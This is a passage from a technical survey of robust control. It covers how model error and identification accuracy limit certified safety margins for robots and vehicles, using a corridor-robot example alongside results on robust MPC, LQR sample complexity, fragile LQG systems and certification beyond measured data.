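In the corridor, L is 1 and the extra term is 0.04. The steering turns an offset e into 0.8e, so the predicted distance is 0.5 − 0.8|e|. With γ = 0.2, the condition requires this distance to be at least 0.8(0.5 − |e|) + 0.04, or 0.44 − 0.8|e|. The controller satisfies the condition everywhere with 6 cm to spare, which proves that the robot stays safe for all time.

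The condition can also filter the inputs from a controller that nobody has proved safe. At every step, the filter passes the proposed input if it satisfies the condition and otherwise substitutes the nearest input that does. At an offset of 0.35 m and with γ = 0.2, a filter that ignored the model error would let the robot move up to 3 cm closer to the wall, whereas the robust filter requires it to move at least 1 cm farther away.

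Finding h is difficult. At the wall, the condition requires the robot to move 4 cm away in a single step. If its motors can manage only 3 cm, no permitted input satisfies the condition and the proof fails. For a machine with momentum, such as a car, h must also account for speed, because distance from the wall alone doesn't determine whether the car can stop in time. Althoff, Frehse and Girard describe the related method of *barrier certificates*, which show that no trajectory can cross from negative to positive values of a function. They say the method works well if a suitable function can separate the reachable states from the unsafe ones, which depends on how far apart the two sets are and how complicated the reachable set is.

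### A game against the disturbance

Neither a tube nor a barrier function that fails tells engineers whether a better controller would succeed. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* answers that question by treating safety as a game. The controller tries to keep the machine as far as possible from the unsafe set, and an opponent picks the error from the envelope that brings it as close as possible. Let Vₖ(x) be the smallest distance to the unsafe set that the controller can guarantee over the next k steps from state x. With no steps left, V₀(x) is just the present distance h(x). For longer games,

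Vₖ₊₁(x) = the smaller of h(x) and max over u of min over d of Vₖ(f(x, u) + d).

Read from the inside out, the recursion has the opponent choose the worst error d after seeing the input u, and the controller choose u to minimize the harm from that error. A state is safe for k steps if Vₖ is positive there. In continuous time, the recursion becomes the partial differential equation that gives the method its name.

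Suppose the corridor robot can steer by at most 3 cm per step while the error can still reach 4 cm. From the centre line, the opponent pushes the robot to 4 cm. The robot steers back to 1 cm, and the opponent pushes it to 5 cm. The robot ends each step a centimetre farther out and reaches the wall on the 47th. No controller can do better, so engineers can stop looking for one and either fit a stronger motor or show by measurement that the error is smaller. If the robot can steer by 5 cm, it can stay safe indefinitely from any start between the walls. The analysis is still pessimistic about real floors, because it lets the opponent choose each push in response to the robot's input, and a real slope does not react to that input.

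Computers usually store V on a grid of states, and Althoff, Frehse and Girard note that the amount of computation rises sharply with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a car with four state variables needs 100 million values, which fit in a laptop's memory. A quadcopter with twelve needs 10²⁴ values, which would fill eight trillion one-terabyte disks at eight bytes per value. The grid solution is also approximate, so a strict certificate needs a bound on the numerical error.

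### Planning with tightened constraints

Tubes need no such grid, and a planner can compute one while it chooses the route. *Model predictive control* (MPC) plans a sequence of inputs over the next several steps, applies only the first, observes the new state and plans again. An ordinary planner would let the predicted path run right along the safety limit, where the slightest model error causes a collision. In robust MPC the limit moves inwards by the width of the tube, which is known as *constraint tightening*. If the planned offset at step k is zₖ and the tube extends rₖ to either side, the plan must satisfy

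|zₖ| ≤ 0.5 − rₖ.

The corridor robot applies the planned input plus a correction of −0.2 times the difference between its real and planned offsets. With this feedback, the planned offset may reach 0.46 m after one step, 0.428 m after two, and 0.3 m in the long run. Without it, the limit falls by 0.04 m per step, from 0.46 m after one step to 0.38 m after three, and no plan is possible on the thirteenth. The planner therefore has to account for the corrections the robot will make.

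That correction also uses some of the robot's steering. The difference can reach 0.2 m, so the correction can reach 4 cm. If the robot can move sideways by at most 10 cm per step, the plan may use only 6 cm of that.

In a nonlinear model, feedback both narrows the tube and reduces the linearisation error, which grows with the square of the tube's width and widens the next slice. *Robust Optimal Control for Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (2023) shows this by splitting the uncertainty at each step into uncertain parameters, outside disturbances, and a linearisation term proportional to the squared deviation from the plan. Feedback that halves the deviation therefore cuts the linearisation term to a quarter.

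Planners differ in when they compute the tightening. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) computes it in advance, which suits an envelope of fixed size. It chooses the feedback to keep the tightening small, which enlarges the region of starting states from which the controller works. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) lets the envelope depend on the state and input, and includes the predicted tube size as a variable in the planning problem. This favors paths that avoid regions where the model is poor, because the tube is wider there and the limits are stricter.

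### Choosing the response to each error

Ideally, the computer would choose the plan and the feedback together, but this is hard to do directly. If the robot corrects a fraction g of its offset at each step, a single error shrinks to (1 − g)ᵏ times its original size after k steps. The tube width is then a complicated function of g, and with several states and a different feedback at each step, a solver can easily get stuck at a poor solution.

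*System level synthesis* (SLS) avoids this by making the traces themselves the unknowns. Let Φˣₖⱼ be the effect that an error at step j has on the state at step k, and Φᵘₖⱼ its effect on the input. For a linear model with matrices A and B, the real state is the planned state plus the sum of these effects, and they must obey

Φˣ at step k + 1 = A · Φˣ at step k + B · Φᵘ at step k.

The unknowns enter this equation linearly. The tube is the sum of the effects of all earlier errors, so its width is easy to bound. For the corridor robot, Φˣ for an error of 4 cm is the sequence 4, 3.2, 2.6 cm and so on, and the tightening is the sum of the terms so far. For linear models the search is *convex*, which means a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. For a nonlinear model, the planner linearises around its current plan, solves the resulting problem and adjusts the plan.

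### A planner with learned error bounds

Srinivasan and colleagues combined SLS with conformal calibration in February 2026. Their nominal model is a neural network trained on recorded transitions. A second network predicts, for each state and input, the shape and rough size of the likely model error, as an ellipsoid around the predicted next state. Conformal calibration on separate data then scales the ellipsoid until it has the desired coverage. The planner feeds the ellipsoids into SLS, computes the tube and tightens the constraints. After each step, it adds the newly observed error to the calibration data.

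Ordinary conformal prediction would require the planned states to be exchangeable with the calibration data, which they aren't, since the planner picks them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore give each calibration point the weight ρ^distance, where the distance runs from that point to the planned state and input and ρ is at most 1. Nearby points count for more. The weights repair the mismatch only partly, and the guarantee contains a term for the rest. The probability that an error escapes its ellipsoid at step k is at most

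σₖ = αₖ + 2 · Σ wᵢ · TVᵢ + γₖ.

Here αₖ is the miss rate the engineers asked for, and wᵢ is the weight of calibration point i after scaling. TVᵢ is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of error scores at that point and at the planned point, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. The weighted sum is the *coverage gap*. The last term grows with the longest axis of the tube, because the planner computes the ellipsoid at the planned state, while the real machine may be anywhere in the tube.

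All steps of a plan are safe with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the σₖ. Srinivasan and colleagues plan 15 steps ahead with αₖ = 0.1/15, so the guarantee would be 90% if the other two terms were zero. When the planner replans at every step, the bound becomes 1 minus the sum of the first-step risks of all the plans. Even with no coverage gap, this bound falls to zero after 150 plans.

The size of the gap depends on ε, which is not known from the data. The theory assumes that the total variation distance grows by at most ε per unit of distance between two points. For the car in the tests, ρ is 0.97, and a randomly drawn calibration point lies about ten units from a state with low speed and gentle steering. That point still gets nearly three quarters of the weight of one at the planned state, so the weighting hardly favours nearby data. The gap term can then reach about 20ε per step,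 or 300ε over 15 steps. To keep the 15-step total below 10%, ε would have to be less than about 1/3,000.

The assumption also fits poorly with the paper's setting, where the same state and input always produce the same next state, so the score at each point is a fixed number. If the scores at two points differ at all, the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, however close together the points are. A gradual drift between distributions is more plausible for a machine whose errors vary randomly between trials.

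Huang and colleagues evaluated the formula for a simulated vehicle with six state variables. With up to 100 calibration points, the ellipsoids were infinitely large, because a miss rate of 0.1/15 has a finite threshold only if the points' weights sum to at least 149. With 150 to 400 points, most or all of the ellipsoids were finite, but the median sum of the σₖ was about 30, and the guarantee is already empty at a sum of 1. The coverage gap and the tube term contributed about 15 each. They checked fixed plans, replaced the learned ellipsoids with a local estimate and left out the online updates, so they did not test the full planner. Still, the result suggests that the evidence for the planner's safety has to come more from its test runs than from the stated probability.

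Srinivasan and colleagues ran those tests in simulation, with known equations standing in for the real machine. They compared their planner with one that has no tightening and one that uses a ball of fixed size instead of the ellipsoids. The friction car had to cross a strip that the training data did not cover and where the steering pulled towards the obstacle. The quadcopter, with twelve state variables, had to fly round a sphere inside a shell 0.2 m thick where an unmodelled force pulled it down.

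| Simulated test | No tightening | Fixed ball | Ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car within its training data, successful runs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Friction car, successful runs | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Quadcopter, successful runs | 4 of 10 | no result | 8 of 10 |
| Car, mean planning time | 53 ms | 127 ms | 127 ms |
| Quadcopter, mean planning time | 63 ms | no result | 222 ms |

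Within the training data, the tightening added little conservatism. The mean closest approach to the centre of an obstacle of 1 m radius rose from 1.15 m to 1.21 m for the car and from 1.32 m to 1.46 m for the friction car. The difference between nine and ten successes could easily be luck, and by the formula for N samples, ten successes out of ten show only that the success rate is at least 74%, at 95% confidence. The quadcopter result is stronger evidence, although two of its ten runs still failed. One of those failures was numerical and did not end in a collision.

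In another test, the car's whole run was outside its training data. The prediction errors initially lay outside the ellipsoids and moved inside only as new measurements came in, so the envelope failed when the planner had the least relevant data. Using fewer old calibration points helped because each new one then had more weight. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried biasing the planner toward regions near its data. On a course with an unfamiliar patch in the middle, the biased planner took a longer route around it, which cut the mean prediction error to about an eighth of its value without the bias.

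Their software also takes two shortcuts. It improves the plan once per step instead of repeating the calculation until it converges, and it leaves out the bound on the linearisation error, which they report is small in practice. Without that bound, the computed tube may not contain every state that the allowed errors can produce. Even with these shortcuts, planning each 50 ms step for the quadcopter took 222 ms on a laptop, so a real quadcopter would have flown more than four steps before the next input was ready.

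## How the safety margin depends on identification accuracy

The 4 cm envelope allowed for a push that can change at every step but otherwise treated the corridor robot's model as exact. Engineers usually have to estimate the model's coefficients from data, so the coefficients contain errors too. More measurements reduce these errors but not the pushes, so they can shrink only part of the margin in a worst-case certificate.

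### An uncertain coefficient in the corridor

Suppose the corridor floor is slightly domed or dished, so that the robot drifts outwards or inwards in proportion to its offset. The engineers estimate this effect from N measurements, after which they know the coefficient in the model to within δ:

e(next) = (0.8 ± δ) · e + d, with |d| ≤ 0.04.

In the worst case the coefficient is 0.8 + δ and every push points outwards. The tube stops growing where r = (0.8 + δ) · r + 0.04, which gives

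r = 0.04 / (0.2 − δ).

When δ = 0, this equals the 0.2 m from the original calculation. The error in a statistical estimate typically shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so we use δ = 1/√N as an illustration.

| Samples N | Uncertainty δ | Worst offset |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 | no limit |
| 70 | 0.120 | 0.50 m |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.40 m |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.27 m |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.23 m |
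| 11,000 | 0.010 | 0.21 m |

With 25 samples, the floor might push the robot outwards as fast as the steering brings it back. With 26 to 69 samples, the robot's offset has a limit, but that limit lies beyond the walls at 0.5 m. This controller therefore cannot be certified for runs of unlimited length with fewer than about 70 samples. Going from 100 samples to 400 lowers the limit by 13 cm, while the next 1,200 samples lower it by only 4 cm.

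More data cannot bring the offset below 0.20 m, because the pushes alone can drive the robot that far. Lowering that limit requires changing the robot or its controller. For example, tyres that cut the push from 4 cm to 3 cm would give an offset of 0.30 m with 100 samples and 0.15 m with unlimited data.

Combining both kinds of error in one interval loses some of the benefit. With 100 samples, the coefficient error can reach 5 cm at the wall, so an interval that is valid across the whole corridor must allow pushes of 9 cm everywhere. This raises the worst offset from 0.40 m to 0.45 m.

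Steering harder can also reduce the worst offset. If the robot corrects a fraction g of its offset at each step, the worst offset becomes 0.04/(g − δ), which is 0.10 m for g = 0.5 and 100 samples. But this assumes the engineers know how strongly the robot responds to a steering command. If the response is uncertain by a fraction b, the worst offset is 0.04/(g(1 − b)). Harder steering then amplifies the model error along with the correction, so the uncertainty widens the tube by the same factor, 1/(1 − b), for every g.

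### The cost of model error in linear-quadratic control

Researchers have worked out this dependence most fully for the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), a standard problem in which the machine obeys

x(next) = A · x + B · u + w.

Here w is random noise. The aim is to minimise the long-run average of a weighted sum of the squared states and inputs, where the engineers choose the weights. If they know A and B, a standard formula gives the best controller, u = K* · x. Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026) caution in *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* that the linear theory depends on simplifications that often fail in real systems, such as easy exploration and the ability to separate estimation from control.

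Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analysed what happens when engineers have to estimate A and B. Their method estimates both matrices by least squares, bounds the errors by ε_A and ε_B, and computes a controller that is stable for every pair of matrices within those bounds. If J is the square root of the average cost and J* its lowest possible value, the theorem states that

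(J − J*)/J* ≤ 5ζ, where ζ = (ε_A + ε_B · ‖K*‖) · Ψ,

provided that ζ is at most 1/5. (For the cost itself, the factor is about 10 instead of 5.) The size of K* multiplies ε_B because a controller that uses large inputs suffers more from an error in their effect.

Ψ is the closed-loop sensitivity, the H∞ norm from disturbance to state under the best controller. For the corridor robot it equals 5, since a steady push of 4 cm eventually displaces the robot by 20 cm. A machine whose controller barely holds it steady has a large Ψ, so it needs a more accurate model.

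If steering by a fifth of the offset is optimal and only the floor's shape is uncertain, ζ is 5δ. The condition then requires δ to be at most 0.04, which takes at least 625 samples, although with 26 or more the robot is already stable for every coefficient in the range. The proof needs the condition, but a design that doesn't meet it can still work.

### How the proof works

Take any controller and let Φˣ and Φᵘ be its responses on the estimated model, as in system level synthesis. On the real machine, the matrices differ from the estimates by Δ_A and Δ_B, so each response produces an extra error,

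Δ = Δ_A · Φˣ + Δ_B · Φᵘ,

which acts on the machine like a new disturbance. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if ‖Δ‖ is below 1, and

J on the machine ≤ (J on the estimated model) / (1 − ‖Δ‖).

Δ is unknown, but engineers can compute an upper bound γ on its size from ε_A, ε_B and the responses. The design program searches for the controller that minimizes (J on the estimated model)/(1 − γ).

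The rest of the proof compares the program's choice with K*, the best controller for the real machine. Nobody knows K* either, but it is one of the candidates in the search. By the same argument with model and machine exchanged, its cost on the estimated model is at most J*/(1 − ζ), and its γ is at most √2 · ζ/(1 − ζ). The program's choice scores at least as well as this candidate, so

J ≤ J* / (1 − (1 + √2)ζ),

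which is at most (1 + 5ζ) · J* when ζ ≤ 1/5.

Engineers cannot evaluate ζ in advance because it depends on the real machine. They instead get their certificate from the program, which either finds a controller with γ below 1 or reports that the uncertainty is too large for it to find one.

The argument limits only the size of Δ_A and Δ_B. Dean and colleagues point out that it never uses the fact that these errors stay the same from step to step, so it allows for errors that change at every step. They expect that a method using this fact would be less conservative.

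### From test runs to excess cost

Combining the theorem with a bound on the least-squares errors shows how the excess cost depends on the amount of data. With probability 1 − η and enough test runs N, Dean and colleagues prove that the relative excess is at most

C · σ_w · Ψ · (1/√λ + ‖K*‖/σ_u) · √((n + p) · log(1/η) / N).

C is a constant, n and p are the numbers of states and inputs, and σ_w and σ_u are the sizes of the noise and of the random test inputs. λ measures how strongly the tests excite the direction of the state that is hardest to move. Halving the excess takes four times as many runs, or test inputs large enough to double the signal relative to the noise. The formula also reflects that an unstable machine is harder to control than a heavily damped one but easier to identify, because it amplifies the test signals.

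The constants in the error formula mean that a guaranteed bound requires a very large number of test runs. Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated, slightly unstable system with three states and three inputs. Their formula needs about 1.5 million runs on that system to guarantee at 95% confidence that the error in B is below 0.1, when the largest entries of B are 1. They therefore estimated the errors with the bootstrap, which simulates many new data sets from the fitted model and records how much the estimates vary. With enough runs, the bootstrap figures were about twice the true errors. However, the bootstrap figures have no comparable proof, and Dean and colleagues recommend the formulas for mission-critical systems.

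When the identification was repeated 100 times with 60 test runs each, a controller designed as if the estimate were exact stabilised the real system only about 80 times, and nothing warned the user of the failures. When it did stabilise the system, it often had a lower cost than the robust controller. The robust controllers improved by nearly an order of magnitude when the program only had to guarantee stability and minimised the cost on the estimated model. Much of the extra cost therefore came from the pessimistic objective rather than the stability guarantee.

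### Designing on the estimate alone

Treating the estimate as exact is called *certainty equivalence*. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the excess cost of certainty equivalence is at most proportional to ε² once the estimation error ε is small enough. The bound for the robust design is proportional to ε. Since ε usually shrinks like 1/√N, ten times as much data cuts the certainty-equivalence bound tenfold but the robust bound only about threefold.

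The cost curve is flat at its lowest point, so small steering errors raise the cost only slightly. If the cost weights squared inputs twenty times as heavily as squared offsets, the optimal steering for the corridor robot is a fifth of the offset. Steering that is 10% too strong or too weak raises the average cost by only about 0.6%, and a 20% error raises it by 2 to 3%.

Certainty equivalence guarantees stability only when ε is small, and its proof requires a far smaller ε than the proof for the robust design. With both A and B uncertain by ε, the corridor robot satisfies the condition for the robust theorem at ε = 1/30, which takes 900 samples if ε = 1/√N. The condition for certainty equivalence requires ε below about 1/530, which takes some 280,000 samples. Neither threshold is the point where the robot would become unstable. Still, Mania and colleagues conclude from the two bounds that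 robustness matters when the uncertainty is moderate, and simulations by Dean and colleagues are consistent with this.

The quadratic result also doesn't apply to the safety margin, because it describes the average cost the machine actually incurs, whereas a certificate must allow for the worst coefficient in the range while the true one is unknown. In the corridor, the extra offset is 0.2δ/(0.2 − δ), or roughly δ metres when δ is small, so quadrupling the data only halves it.

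Engineers can combine the approaches by designing the controller on the estimated model and then checking it against the envelope. The condition ‖Δ‖ < 1 applies to any controller, including one designed without accounting for model error. If the check succeeds, they keep the better average performance and also have a stability certificate.

### Adding safety limits

A controller with a low average cost can still drive a robot into a wall. In *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018) required every state and input to stay within limits for all disturbances up to a given size. Their optimisation program tightens each limit twice, once for the disturbances and once for the effect of the model error. The second tightening contains the factor τ/(1 − τ), where τ bounds the peak-to-peak gain of Δ. They prove that if the program finds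 a solution with τ and γ below 1, the controller stabilises the real machine and keeps it within the limits.

For the corridor robot, starting on the centre line with only the floor's shape uncertain, τ is 5δ. The disturbances take up 0.2 m and the model error another 0.2 · τ/(1 − τ). The sum is

0.2 / (1 − 5δ) = 0.04 / (0.2 − δ),

the same formula as before. The threshold at about 70 samples is the point where the two tightenings together fill the corridor.

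Learning and safety also compete for the same space. To estimate the model, the robot has to try inputs it would not otherwise use, and these push it towards the walls. The 2018 method adds bounded random inputs to a controller that is already safe. If the corridor robot adds random steering of up to η at each step, the worst offset is (0.04 + η)/(0.2 − δ), so it can afford

η ≤ 0.06 − 0.5δ.

The safety margin allows 3.5 cm of random steering when δ is 0.05, 1 cm when δ is 0.1, and none when δ is 0.12. A robot that starts with too little knowledge therefore cannot obtain a certificate by experimenting. The method requires an initial estimate with known error bounds, and the 2018 paper notes that no safety guarantee is possible without one.

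The controller in that method stays fixed until data collection ends. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) describes an algorithm that improves the controller during a single run while staying within the limits.

### Fragile systems

Some machines need a far more accurate model than others of similar size. In continuous time, LQR with a fully measured state tolerates a sizeable error in the strength of the motors. LQG control uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy sensors that don't measure all of it, then applies the LQR formula to the estimate. Doyle showed with a 1978 counterexample that LQG's tolerance for the same error can be arbitrarily small.

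Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, turned this observation into a minimum amount of data. They consider any method that maps N recorded runs to a linear controller. Once N is large enough, some machine in a small neighbourhood of the one under study has an expected excess cost of at least

(1/4) · H / (F · N)

when one parameter is unknown. H measures how sharply the cost rises when the design uses a wrong value of the parameter. F is the *Fisher information*, which measures how much one run reveals about it. Certainty equivalence eventually achieves twice this lower bound, so no other method can improve on its long-run excess cost by more than a factor of two.

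The paper's version of Doyle's example is a machine with two states, both of which double at every step without control. The sensor reads only the first state, and the motor's strength is unknown. The parameter σ sets both the variance of the sensor noise and the penalty on motor use. As σ falls, the best achievable cost settles at a constant, but H grows as 2048/σ^1.5. With data from a fixed stabilising controller, F also settles at a constant, so a hundredfold reduction in σ requires a thousand times as much data for the same excess cost. Less sensor noise and a lower penalty on motor use make learning harder here because the optimal controller becomes so aggressive that the loop is almost unstable. Designers can restore some robustness by assuming more sensor noise than there is, but the controller then no longer achieves the optimal cost.

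In discrete time, the fragility remains even when the whole state is measured. With both states measured, the same machine tolerates an excess in motor strength of less than 2√σ. With σ = 0.0001, a motor 2% stronger than the model predicts makes the loop unstable.

Another of their examples is a cart that moves along a line. The motor changes its velocity, and the sensor reads the velocity minus ξ times the position. This system is *non-minimum-phase*, so its output often moves the wrong way at first after a command. When ξ is small, the sensor reading barely depends on the position. The unknown parameter describes how the position affects the velocity, as it would on a curved track. Reducing ξ tenfold multiplies the lower bound on the excess cost by about 10,000. The optimal cost rises by a factor of about 1,000, so the bound grows about tenfold relative to the optimal cost.

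Sensitivity and poor information can also occur together. In a third example, H grows in proportion to a sensor setting s, while F shrinks as 1/s². The data requirement therefore grows as s³, even though the optimal cost approaches 28. If the formulas for large s already hold at s = 10, keeping the excess cost within 1% requires at least 4,100 time steps of data. Adding test inputs with a standard deviation of 10 reduces that to about 400.

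In a related example with different noise, a larger s improves control performance but makes the unknown parameter harder to identify, so the best sensor setting depends on how much data the engineers expect to collect.

These results concern average cost, not a physical limit. They matter for certificates because small model errors have large consequences for a machine with a high H. Lee and colleagues also cite experiments in which a learning algorithm balanced a pole on a cart from partial observations and needed far more samples for the versions that robust control theory classes as fragile.

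### Unstable machines and limited bandwidth

An unstable machine limits the margin even if the engineers choose the best possible controller. Feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω at the machine's output by |S(ω)|, where S = 1/(1 + GK) is the *sensitivity function*. Values below 1 mean that the feedback suppresses the disturbance, and values above 1 mean that it amplifies it. Bode's integral theorem fixes the balance between the two. If the machine has one unstable motion that grows at rate p, and the loop's gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

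∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π · p, over all frequencies from zero upwards.

For a stable machine, the integral is zero, so suppression at some frequencies requires amplification at others. For an unstable machine, the total amplification must exceed the total suppression.

Motors and sensors respond only up to some frequency Ω, the *available bandwidth*. Above it the feedback does almost nothing, so |S| is close to 1 and adds almost nothing to the integral. The whole area has to fit below Ω, and the peak of |S| must therefore be at least

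e^(π · p / Ω).

Suppose a deviation grows at a rate of 3 per second, so that it roughly doubles every quarter of a second. The peak must then be at least 1.37 with a bandwidth of 30 radians per second, 2.6 with 10, and 4.8 with 6. At these minimum values, the controller cannot suppress any disturbance.

A high peak in |S| also limits how wrong the model may be. The small-gain test from the linear theory requires W · |T| < 1, where W bounds the relative model error. Since S + T = 1, |T| is at least |S| − 1. If |S| peaks at 4.8, |T| is at least 3.8 at that frequency, so the relative error there must stay below about 26% for the test to prove stability. For the doubling machine of Lee and colleagues, the discrete-time version of the theorem gives a peak of at least 4, whatever σ is, so the error at the peak must stay below a third. Redesigning the controller cannot relax either requirement,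 but faster motors or a less unstable machine can.

### Data for worst-case identification

The rate 1/√N assumes random noise, which averages out over many measurements. If the engineers know only the noise's maximum size ν, the noise may not average out, because it could take values that hide an error. The required number of measurements can then grow exponentially.

Suppose the response to a single pulse lasts n steps, so that each output is a weighted sum of the last n inputs plus noise of size at most ν. The engineers want to bound the sum of the absolute errors in the n weights, which is the peak-to-peak gain of the model error. If two sets of weights both fit the data and h is their difference, then the sum of the last n inputs weighted by h is at most 2ν in size at every measured step. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, this sum equals |h₁| + … + |hₙ| only when each of those inputs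 is at full strength and has the same sign as its weight in h. To guarantee that |h₁| + … + |hₙ| is at most 2ν, the smallest possible bound, the test has to include every pattern of n signs. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such patterns, counting a pattern and its opposite as one.

For n = 32, that makes about two billion patterns, which would take eight months to test at a hundred per second. A set of 32 well-chosen patterns takes only about a thousand time steps, but guarantees only a total within a factor of √32, or about 5.7, of the smallest possible one. *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (2026) cites research on this worst-case complexity.

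The requirement is milder with random noise. Dean and colleagues cite proofs that the number of samples needed to identify such a response grows only polynomially, and *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Robust Control from Coarse-Grained Identification* (2017) gives upper and lower bounds under different limits on the test inputs. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) reports that ordinary least squares is close to the best possible method when the state is fully measured.

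*Minimax Lower Bounds for H∞-Norm Estimation* (2018) shows that measuring only the size of a nominal model's error does not save data in the worst case. If the test inputs are fixed in advance, estimating the H∞ norm of an unknown system takes as much data as identifying the system itself. Choosing each input based on earlier results lowers the proven minimum only by a logarithmic factor, and the paper leaves open whether any method can reach that minimum.

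If a model's structure is too simple, more data cannot remove all of its error. Boczar, Matni and Recht (2019), in *Finite-Data Performance Guarantees for the Output-Feedback Control of an Unknown System*, studied controllers that see only a noisy output. If the model covers the full pulse response of length r, and the energy of each test input is limited, the controller's performance after m experiments falls short of the optimum by an amount at most proportional to √(r/m). If the model omits the tail of the response, the bound gains a term that is proportional to the tail's size and does not shrink as m grows. If the tail is too large, the theorem gives no guarantee. Lengthening the model shrinks the tail but adds coefficients to estimate.

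Lee and colleagues find the same effect in a variant of Doyle's example. Engineers fix one motor coefficient at a value off by ε and estimate only the other. The excess cost then settles near a value proportional to ε² · H. This value can be very large on a fragile machine, even if ε is tiny.

### Experiments aimed at the errors that matter

Since the excess cost depends on H/F, an experiment is most useful when it provides information about the parameters with large H. Suppose there are two parameters, and an error in the first adds 100 times as much excess cost as an equal error in the second. If engineers can divide N equally informative measurements between them, the expected excess is proportional to 100/N₁ + 1/N₂. An equal split gives 202/N. The best split devotes ten times as many measurements to the first parameter and gives 121/N, a 40% reduction. If there were ten parameters and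 only one mattered, measuring only that one would reduce the excess by 90% compared with an equal split.

Data from normal operation can lack the information needed for a new controller. If the corridor robot always steers back by a fifth of its offset, its data determine the combined coefficient A − 0.2B = 0.8 but not A and B separately. The values A = 1 and B = 1 fit, as do A = 1.1 and B = 1.5, and both pairs predict the same behavior under the present controller. The overcorrecting controller, which steers back by 1.8 times the offset, gives a coefficient of −0.8 with the first pair, so the robot settles down, and −1.6 with the second, so it swings into a wall. Adding random steering to the runs makes it possible to tell the two pairs apart. Lee and colleagues describe this loss of information for a general LQR controller and recommend the same remedy.

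Identification accuracy also depends on the size of the test signal. In a least-squares estimate of the corridor coefficient, tripling the robot's measurement offsets improves accuracy as much as taking nine times as many samples, as long as the linear model still holds at the larger offsets. Larger offsets also bring the robot closer to the walls, where it has less room for random steering.

Choosing the best experiment is circular, because H and F depend on the parameters that the experiment is meant to find. Lee and colleagues suggest handling a similar difficulty in choosing the sensor by planning for the worst parameter value in a plausible set. Engineers could also proceed in stages, using a rough first estimate to plan the next experiment.

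### Certified margin against data length

Wang and Angeli (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data*, measured directly how a certified tube shrinks as data accumulates. They assume a known limit on the sensor noise and keep every pair of matrices A and B that is consistent with all the measurements. They then compute one feedback controller that works for the whole set, and an invariant tube that holds for every member. For ellipsoidal tubes, the radius is

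r = d / (1 − c),

where d is the largest disturbance and c the slowest rate at which old errors shrink for any matrices in the set. The corridor formula has the same form, with d = 0.04 and c = 0.8 + δ.

The test system is a simulated flight vehicle with two states. Recordings ranged from 10 to 1,000 steps and noise limits from 0.01 to 0.09, with random inputs of up to 3. Across these combinations, the difference in area between the certified tube and one computed from the true matrices generally fell with longer recordings and lower noise. With 1,000 steps and the lowest noise, it was about 1.0% for tubes with flat sides and 5.2% for ellipsoids, which correspond to margins of roughly 0.5% and 2.6% in width.

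As these figures show, identification error can add little to the safety margin when the model has the right structure and the test inputs are large compared with the noise. The figures don't measure any loss from the choice of controller, because both tubes in each comparison use the feedback that the program derived from the data. Computing the tighter, flat-sided tubes also requires listing the corners of the set of possible matrices, and the number of corners can grow rapidly with the number of states.

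Part of the margin depends on the calculation, not the data. In a single-state test with a fixed 100-step recording, Wang and Angeli compared an exact stability condition with a looser one that is easier to compute for large systems. Both used the same set of possible models, but the looser condition produced a wider tube, and the difference grew as they raised the noise limit from 0.1 to 0.2.

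## When the machine leaves the measured conditions

A worst-case certificate covers the real machine only while the machine's states and inputs stay in the certification domain and it behaves as it did when the engineers measured it. An unusual route can take the machine outside that domain, and ordinary wear can change how it behaves. In either case, the old measurements no longer support the error envelope, and any further guarantee needs knowledge from another source.

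### Two machines with the same data

Huang and colleagues proved a limit on what any certifier can conclude from measurements alone. Their proof compares two imaginary machines, which for the corridor robot could be the same robot on two different floors.

1. The engineers have measured the model error only within 0.3 m of the centre line, and the planned inputs take the robot to 0.4 m.
2. Floors A and B are identical wherever the engineers measured, so they produce the same data. Near 0.4 m, floor A pushes the robot a distance a to the left, and floor B pushes it the same distance to the right.
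3. The certifier receives the same data and the same plan for both floors. It therefore computes the same tube for both, or issues no certificate for either.
4. The two robots move identically until they reach 0.4 m. One step later they are 2a apart.
5. A tube that contains both must extend at least a to either side of its centre. The data put no limit on a, so no finite width is enough.

The pushes can grow smoothly from zero, so ruling out sudden jumps in the error does not help. Feedback cannot keep the two robots from separating either, because they are in the same state when the pushes begin and receive the same input.

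Huang and colleagues call the result a trilemma. Once a plan enters a region without data, a certifier can have at most two of these properties:

- The tube contains the path of every machine that fits the data.
- The tube has a finite width.
- The certifier assumes nothing about the error away from the data.

A useful and sound certificate therefore needs an assumption about the error where nobody has measured it.

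A limit on how fast the error can change makes the tube's required width finite, but not zero. Suppose the corridor robot's error changes by at most 0.2 cm per centimetre of offset, and the nearest measurement, 10 cm away, showed no error. The two floors can then push the robot 2 cm in opposite directions, so the tube must extend at least 2 cm on each side.

Later steps can enlarge this separation. For a fixed sequence of inputs, Huang and colleagues prove that the tube's half-width at the end of the plan is at least

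g · a − C · a².

Here g is the factor by which the remaining steps multiply a small deviation, and C corrects for the curvature of the model. If deviations double at every step and the model is linear, the 2 cm becomes 16 cm after three more steps. For a simulated vehicle with six state variables, the largest lower bound was about 4 cm. Measurements closer to the plan reduce the bound because they put a tighter limit on how much the two machines can differ.

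### How ForeReach uses a supplied bound

Their certifier, ForeReach, takes the missing assumption as an input. The engineers supply a matrix L that bounds how fast each component of the error can change with each state and input variable, anywhere in the certification domain. They also supply a bound σ on the measurement error.

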